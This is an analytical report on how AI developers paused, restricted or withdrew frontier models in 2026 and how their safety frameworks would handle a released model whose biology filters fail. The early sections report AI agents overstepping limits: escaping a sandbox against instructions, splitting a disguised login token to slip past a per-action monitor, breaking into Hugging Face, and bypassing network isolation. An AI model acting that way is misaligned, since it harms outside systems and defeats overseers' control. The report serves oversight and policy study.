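The long-horizon model, which OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods, is the only one in the table that was already in use when OpenAI cut off access, and its users were OpenAI's own staff. In May, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when staff began to use the model under monitoring.

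One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat tool, but the contest rules asked entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the contest rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several used it in record-setting entries.

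In another task, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. When a scanner blocked it for using a login token, it split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step might have looked harmless to a monitor that checks one action at a time.

OpenAI paused staff access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One was a command to shut down every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did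 no harm only because it happened to time out.

OpenAI then gave a limited number of staff access again, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks. It had stopped the model, found the cause, tested the repair and returned the model to a few users. Version 2 of the framework sets out no such sequence for a released model. OpenAI mentions no outside test of the repair.

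OpenAI does not mention the Preparedness Framework in its account or say who ordered the pause. The framework's requirement for safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI reinterpreted when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, may have applied. The long-horizon model could carry out long tasks, but OpenAI does not give the model's cybersecurity rating, and the requirement covers only large-scale internal use. If use by staff counts as use, the pause belongs at most in class (b).

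### The August pauses

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on an unreleased model and were not working for customers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored more limited code execution, then cleared the remaining work one item at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

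OpenAI paused work on Astra for a separate reason. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the company's finding, the night before, that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and version 2 does contain that rule. OpenAI applied the rule more than three weeks before it decided, on 1 September, that Astra was Critical.

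The framework supports the Astra pause more firmly than any other decision OpenAI made in these months. The pause was not a withdrawal of a released model, because Astra had no users outside the company.

On 18 August, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the training pause, and wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later, it connected the pause with the break-in. The framework deals mostly with what outsiders might do with a model, so it offered little guidance on a model that had broken out of a test.

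OpenAI also gave its staff a rule for stopping research runs. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes of the activity coming to light. The teams are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI does not mention any further approval they need to pause it.

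The rule resembles the hypothetical overnight shutdown of a released model that O'Brien and colleagues described, with the added merit that doubt leads to a pause. But the rule covers training and evaluation, where a false alarm delays researchers by some hours. OpenAI has announced no equivalent for released models, where a false alarm would interrupt many people at once.

Safety of this kind is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

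### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a model in training got past its network isolation through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. The Insider's Russian report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, adds that the model had contacted an outside chatbot and that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

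The halt almost certainly applied only inside OpenAI, although the announcement covered more than training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that it also covered inference with tools, "defined broadly". Inference means running a finished or partly trained model to get answers from it, so the phrase could literally include a customer asking ChatGPT to search the web, and OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. But IT之家 and The Insider describe a stop to research work and mention no customer who lost a model or a function. Customers would very likely have noticed if OpenAI's best model had lost web search or coding tools for 11 days.

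The models put outsiders at risk even while they had no customers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article based on TechCrunch reporting, links the halt to a series of incidents. In one, an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task, and users' images leaked. Another involved unauthorised access to government websites.

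OpenAI has since cited the halt as evidence that it will give up some of its lead for safety. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said on 30 November that the pause had hurt its competitive position. The published accounts do not give the framework as the reason for the halt or identify the person who ordered it.

At about the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". This wording suggests a delay rather than a cancellation.

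The decision is consistent with version 2's rule on launches, but OpenAI referred only to its standards in general. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, so the decision took nothing away from them. A company finds it much easier to refuse to launch an improved version than to withdraw the version people are paying for.

### Limits on Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

Astra's customers never had access to the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains why the company now rated it Critical. In one expert test, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that, when the browser opened a single file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's condition for release.

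Those safeguards included reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. It also trained Astra to refuse more. On a set of attempted jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

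OpenAI added classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions during use and can stop a task if they find signs that the model is doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may then review the action and decide whether to continue. For a company that uses Astra through the API, the task simply stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

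Stopping one task is a much smaller step than restricting a model, and it can happen in seconds without a decision to withdraw anything. Asking the user makes sense when the model might exceed its instructions, because the user knows those instructions. Asking protects third parties less, because a user in a hurry might approve an action that breaks into someone else's system. OpenAI has to rely on its misuse filters to catch that.

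The same document describes a test that OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI planted tempting targets around the tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, went for those targets in 56% of the tests when run without the safeguards it has in ordinary use, while Astra never did.

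Under version 2, evidence that safeguards are failing should lead OpenAI to review them. The result for Sol was not quite such evidence, because the tests left the safeguards out, but it meant that much more depended on them. OpenAI reported that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, based on tests it ran afterwards. It announced no restriction on Sol. That may well have been right, but customers have only OpenAI's own tests as evidence, and the company did not say whether the SAG had reviewed the question.

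On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that the browser's maker classed as high severity. They had also used it to develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

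At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for authorised work such as simulated break-ins, could use it. OpenAI planned to admit every approved Daybreak Red customer over the following weeks. On the same day, it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to all of them. Access to both models was widening, and the limits, like those on Astra, were terms of a launch, so the test of invocation does not apply.

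The short list of customers would make GPT-6 Cyber easier to withdraw. OpenAI knows who they are, so it could cut off one customer and leave the rest connected, which Anthropic could not do with Fable 5 in June. Withdrawal would not stop attacks that customers had already built with the model.

### Stopping research and stopping a service

By November OpenAI could quickly stop a model inside its own laboratory. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of any research workload within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider explains that each research task must get permission from the system before the model produces an answer, and that the delay arises because permissions are stored briefly. If Control Room fails, all requests to the frontier research models are blocked until it is working again.

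That arrangement would be hard to copy for ChatGPT, where a fault in the control system would cut off every user. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its customer services run on a more centralised system and that it can already take a deployed model offline in an emergency. The 35-second figure does not cover those services, and the report gives no time for them.

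The claim is believable, since OpenAI replaced a faulty GPT-4o in about a day in April 2025. But it covers what engineers are able to do, not who may give the order or on what evidence. OpenAI also has a team on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks of Astra, and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating them. It has not committed to a rating at which it would take a model down.

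On 18 November OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use with tools, so that if one protection fails, another can prevent harm or alert staff to intervene. The reviews determine whether a model may move to the next stage, but no stage follows release to customers.

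OpenAI was also vague about who conducts these reviews. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, which could mean that only some determinations reach the SAG, or could just be loose drafting. In its four posts about these decisions between 20 July and 1 September, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and named neither body. It did not say whether the SSC used its power to order safety measures during these months.

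Staff below the leadership may matter more in an emergency than either committee. Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG for an urgent decision. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained.

### The framework that has yet to appear

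OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would change the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. It also wanted the framework to reflect future models' abilities and the settings in which they work, and intended to involve outside organisations. Axios reported that models were approaching or reaching the framework's previously hypothetical critical thresholds.

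OpenAI is not known to have published the new version, so version 2, from April 2025, still appears to apply. OpenAI's later actions are consistent with this. On 29 September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and on 5 November it rated GPT-6 Cyber with one of version 2's two thresholds. For a released model, OpenAI therefore still promises only to review failing safeguards, and decides for itself what to do next.

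The practices OpenAI published on 29 September deal with reinforcement learning. They include cleaning the training data, keeping records that an agent cannot alter, and setting up an alert that reaches a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run. OpenAI stated that the practices do not cover internal or external deployment. It also wants to require safety cases for its models, but called them an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

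In OpenAI's most recent proposal, on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for common limits on how far future AI models may surpass human abilities. According to InfoCom's summary of their essay, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass one of the agreed limits. For the first limit, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

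They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. And if customers connect a released model to better tools that make it much better at hacking, its perplexity does not change.

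## The frameworks now in force, applied to one case

As far as is publicly known, the frameworks in force in December 2026 were version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The hypothetical case below tests what each company has promised to do about a model that customers already use.

### The case

A developer releases a model on 1 March. The developer's tests put the model slightly below its threshold for biological weapons, but it switches on its biology filters as a precaution. It sells the model through its own apps and API and through two cloud companies, which run their own copies with the developer's filters attached. The first cloud company accepts anyone with a credit card, while the second sells only to hospitals and drug companies that it has checked.

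Six weeks later, on 12 April, the developer's testers try a better way of prompting the model and find that it can guide a person with basic training through making a known pathogen. They also find that the filters miss 10% of harmful biology requests. The developer knows of no misuse. Its engineers can build a better filter, but it won't be ready until 24 May.

If a safeguard misses one request in ten, an attacker can reword a blocked question and try again until one gets through. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. After 22 attempts it is about 90%. But each blocked attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the account, and someone making a weapon needs many answers. The danger therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer bans people who keep trying.

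The companies define the threshold slightly differently. Anthropic and OpenAI ask whether the model helps people with a basic technical background. Google asks whether it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google might decide from the same test result that the model had reached only its lower tier, for harm that is significant but not severe. In this hypothetical case, the model crosses all three thresholds.

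### Anthropic

For models that can help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained to catch requests for such help. Of all the clauses in the three frameworks, this one comes closest to setting a minimum standard for a filter in use. The filters in the case fall below that standard if the first classifiers would miss only 5 of 100 requests on the April test, but meet it if the first classifiers would miss 12.

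Anthropic would have to run its old classifiers on the new test to find out, and it hasn't promised to do so. The standard also gets easier to meet as attackers improve, because a new jailbreak may defeat the old classifiers as well as the current ones.

Anthropic does not say what happens to the model if its filters fall short. Until February 2026 it promised interim measures or withdrawal, but now it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

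The chief executive and the RSO would decide whether to keep the model on sale. The RSO also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and so would rule on whether the filters had broken the policy. Anthropic's is the only one of the three frameworks to mention anything like the two resellers, because it has the RSO review major contracts with deployment partners. Under the policy, nobody can overrule the decision. The board and the LTBT must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks from other companies' models.

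The directors might hear of the problem sooner through a staff complaint, since Anthropic must promptly notify them of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic could choose whether to tell the public.

### How long the public could wait for a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports three to six months apart. Each covers the models on public sale on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The wait for a report that covers a new model is longest when Anthropic releases the model the day after a coverage date.

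If Anthropic publishes a report on 30 March with a coverage date of 28 February, that report would not have to cover the model released a day later, on 1 March. The next report is due by 30 September, so the first report that has to cover the model could appear 213 days after its release and 171 days after the discovery on 12 April. By then the better filter would have been running for four months. At the shortest interval between reports, the next one would appear on 30 June, 79 days after the discovery.

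Anthropic can take as long to report a discovery as it can to report on a model. If the testers had found the problem on 1 September, a day after the coverage date for the September report, Anthropic could have left it for the report due the following March. The policy allows a report to include newer information but does not guarantee that this information will be complete. If Anthropic withdrew the model before 31 August, the September report would not have to cover the model, although Anthropic would probably have to mention the withdrawal as a change in its safeguards.

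Anthropic also promises some analyses outside this cycle. Its analysis of riskier internal models covers only misalignment and automated research, so it would not apply here. If the model counted as significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic had already publicly analysed, Anthropic would publish an analysis around its release on 1 March, cutting the 213-day wait to almost nothing. But that analysis would contain the mistaken finding that the model was below the threshold.

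Neither clause clearly requires Anthropic to correct the March analysis in April. One of them applies "when we publicly deploy" a significantly more capable model. The new tests arguably show that the model was significantly more capable all along, but Anthropic would owe the public a new analysis on that basis only if "deploy" covers the whole time it sells the model.

Anthropic also has duties outside the RSP. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and describes the framework as covering biological threats and the response to safety incidents. As a signatory of the European Code of Practice, it may also have to update its report to the AI Office. The public would not necessarily see what Anthropic did under either the framework or the Code.

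### OpenAI

After the discovery, OpenAI's engineers would begin the new filter at once, because OpenAI "will start to work on safeguards" when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before formally deciding that it has. OpenAI would also have to check the evidence that its current filters were failing and review whether its safeguards were still sufficient.

Under the framework, OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets "an efficacy threshold", which that review can use. If OpenAI had required the biology filters to catch 95 of 100 harmful requests, they would now be below the threshold. OpenAI does not promise to publish these thresholds, so outsiders would not know that the filters had fallen short.

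The safeguards can still be sufficient if a filter misses its target. OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims: that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring catches them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. In this case, the third claim might cover the hospitals and drug companies that buy from the second reseller, provided that the reseller's checks are good. For everyone else, OpenAI could argue that its reviewers would ban an attacker before he had collected enough answers. That may well be true if he needs dozens of them over several weeks. But OpenAI would be relying on catching people quickly just when its filters had turned out worse than it thought, and a company could defend almost any weak filter this way.

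The SAG would review the safeguards and make a recommendation, and the chief executive or his delegate would decide. OpenAI's emergency procedure fits the case closely, since its example of an emergency is a change in the company's understanding of a model's safety. But the framework makes the procedure optional. The chief executive could also accept the remaining risk and leave the model unchanged until 24 May. The board could reverse that decision, and the SSC could probably require stricter safeguards under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general.

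The Preparedness Framework would not require OpenAI to tell the public. The company's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, adds some reporting. OpenAI describes it as applying the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its Model Report, which records its risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The April tests would surely provide such grounds. But OpenAI will update the report "as appropriate" and only after completing a new risk assessment, for which it sets no deadline.

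OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. If the clock started at release, it would do so by 1 September. It considers an update unnecessary if:

1. the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
2. it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month; or
3. the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European Code.

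The model is the same as it was on 1 March, and only OpenAI's knowledge of it has changed. Taken literally, the first exception would therefore excuse OpenAI from correcting a report that it knew to be wrong. The duty to update when the basis for accepting the risk has been undermined should take priority, but the framework doesn't state this. The second exception is also awkward, because customers may keep using the older model for months after a new one appears.

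### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework has a process that "will be applied" to any model reaching a misuse threshold, and the wording is broad enough to include a model already released. Google would improve the safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. It would also have to write a safety case, because the model had crossed a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It would not have needed one in March, when it thought the model was below the threshold. Customers would keep using the model while Google wrote the safety case.

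Google submits material updates of safety cases to "the appropriate governance function", and it would presumably submit this first one as well. The framework doesn't describe what that body does with a released model if it finds the risk unacceptable. By Google's own rule for accepting risk, the company would then have to restrict or withdraw the model, but the reviewers have several factors to weigh before they reach that point:

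- **Effectiveness.** The filters stop 90% of harmful requests on the first attempt.
- **Scope.** Google thinks that small private deployments may carry much less risk than large public ones. That favours keeping the second reseller open and is a reason to act first on the first reseller and Google's own apps.
- **Other companies' models.** If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker filters, Google may conclude that its own adds little risk.
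- **Past incidents.** Google may require less of its safeguards if the record suggests that few people attempt this kind of misuse.

The last factor would mislead in this case, because six weeks without a known incident is weak evidence of safety when a weapon could take months to make.

Google sets no deadline for any of these steps and names no person or body that could overrule the governance function. It aims to inform government authorities if a model past a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material" risk to overall public safety. Google could reasonably argue that a filter catching nine in ten requests is a mitigation, so the clause does not apply. The framework would not require it to inform the public.

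### The three frameworks side by side

The table shows how each framework would apply between 12 April and the arrival of the new filter.

| | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons | The model appears likely to reach High, or there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing | The model reaches a misuse threshold |
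| Measures named | ASL-3 protections or better; a pause, which Anthropic would "strongly consider" | Work on safeguards; a review; then better safeguards or different deployment conditions, if the SAG recommends them | Better safeguards, such as monitoring and user verification; a safety case |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or his delegate, advised by the SAG | "The appropriate governance function" |
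| Power to overrule | Nobody, unless the decision rests largely on the risks from other companies' models | The board; the SSC can probably require safeguards | Nobody named |
| Deadline | None for acting; a Risk Report by 30 September | None for acting; a decision every six months on updating the Model Report | None |
| Disclosure | Public Risk Report, with redactions | Updated Model Report for models under EU law, "as appropriate" | Possibly to governments |
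| Path back to use after a withdrawal | No specific rule | Probably the same review as a launch | Probably the same review as a launch |

The last row shows a bad incentive. If OpenAI or Google withdrew the model on 12 April and brought it back on 24 May, its return would probably count as a new external deployment, the kind of release about which the companies make their firmest promises. OpenAI would need safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk, and Google would need an approved safety case. A company that left the model on sale would not clearly have to meet either condition before 24 May.

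The frameworks set deadlines only for documents, so none of the three companies would miss one by leaving the model unchanged until the new filter arrived.

### Commitments, intentions and options

The verbs account for much of this. Here, a commitment is something the company states it will do, an intention is something it tries, aims or expects to do, and an option is something it allows itself to do. The table gives an example of each from the clauses that could matter in the case.

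| | Commitment | Intention | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | "we may provide public notice" |
| OpenAI | "we will validate the information being received and review the sufficiency of our safeguards" | "strive to recommend further actions that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" | "the Board may reverse a decision" |
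| Google DeepMind | "Material updates to a safety case will be submitted" | "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | "mitigations may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" |

All three commitments in the table are promises to write, review or submit something, so a company could keep them all while an attacker continued rewording his question. The main exception is Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which concerns the filters themselves.

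The options have some value. OpenAI's board could use its power to reverse a decision and take the model off sale in an afternoon, which commitments to write reports would not do. But the directors would first have to learn of the problem, and the framework does not guarantee that they would learn of it in April.

Some commitments also include wording that makes them optional, such as "as appropriate" in OpenAI's promise to update its Model Report. OpenAI's one intention in the table may work against withdrawal, because taking a popular model off sale is the most disruptive measure the SAG could recommend. But the SAG must still choose a measure that reduces the risk, so recommending no change to the filters would not meet the clause either.

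### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviewers have mostly judged the frameworks as a whole, and often in earlier versions. METR found conditions for halting deployment plans in nine of twelve companies' policies, but it reviewed version 2.2 of the RSP and version 3.0 of Google's framework, both since replaced. Anthropic would probably still be among the nine today because it promises to delay deployment in certain competitive situations. Those promises cover only models past its threshold for automated AI research, so they would not apply in the biology case.

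OpenAI's framework has not changed since METR's comparison, and critics have been hard on it. One academic paper is titled *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, which is close to literally true for a model already released. OpenAI guarantees that it will start work on safeguards and review the existing ones, but the chief executive may accept whatever risk remains, with or without the SAG's advice. The title overstates the case for launches, because OpenAI does promise not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, although the chief executive also decides when that condition has been met.

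The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible than the old one and welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. Its main complaint about the safeguards sections is that they don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In the invented case, for example, OpenAI has to set an efficacy threshold for its filters, but the rule would allow a threshold of 50 in 100 as well as one of 99.

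OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that, until the new version appears, the only number anyone can hold OpenAI to is the roughly 20% of extra computing power that its new monitoring uses. That number wouldn't help in this case, because it doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through.

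The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, recorded in its worksheet *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) how Google responded when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google tested the model more often and introduced mitigations sooner, which was reasonable for a model that had not reached the CCL itself. This response suggests that, in the invented case, Google would begin with more testing and better filters rather than withdrawal.

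### How much to leave to judgement

The companies have good reasons to avoid a rule such as "withdraw the model if its filters miss more than 5% of harmful requests". The percentage depends on which requests the testers choose, and staff who know that a hard test could lead the company to withdraw its best product have a motive to write an easy one. The same 10% miss rate is alarming for the first reseller, where anyone can open an account, but much less so for the second, where withdrawal would hurt hospitals whose staff are unlikely to be building weapons. Withdrawal would also help little if attackers could get the same assistance from a rival's model the same day.

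Detailed rules also go out of date. Anthropic gave up specifying controls for future models because it had found such lists "overly rigid". Google likewise says it can't always anticipate which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier. A rule written in 2023 might have required a type of filter that nobody now uses.

These arguments support letting the company choose which measure to take more strongly than they support letting it choose when to act or whether to tell anyone. While the company deliberates, the model stays on sale with faulty filters. The people deciding are also responsible for the company's revenue, and Anthropic's and Google's frameworks name nobody who could ordinarily overrule them. If their judgement is poor, outsiders may not find out for months.

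A company could commit to a deadline without committing to a particular remedy. For example, it could promise that within 48 hours of confirming such a finding, it would either restore its filters to a level it had published in advance, by any means it liked, or send all biology requests to an older model below the threshold. The promise would cover its resellers. The chief executive could extend the deadline once, giving written reasons to the board, and the company would have to inform the public within 30 days.

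In the invented case, biology questions would go to the older model by 14 April and return to the newer one on 24 May. Most customers would notice nothing. The drug companies would get worse answers for 40 days, unless the developer was satisfied that the second reseller's checks were good enough to exempt them. The older model would need the April test before taking over, because the new way of prompting might have made it dangerous too.

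OpenAI already follows a similar rule in its own research, where it expects staff to pause a suspicious run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A false alarm about a released model would do more harm. If the April test turned out to be wrong, drug researchers would have needlessly lost access to the better model. But the developer would lose sales every day until it had checked the test, so it would have a strong reason to check quickly, whereas under the present frameworks it loses nothing by checking slowly.
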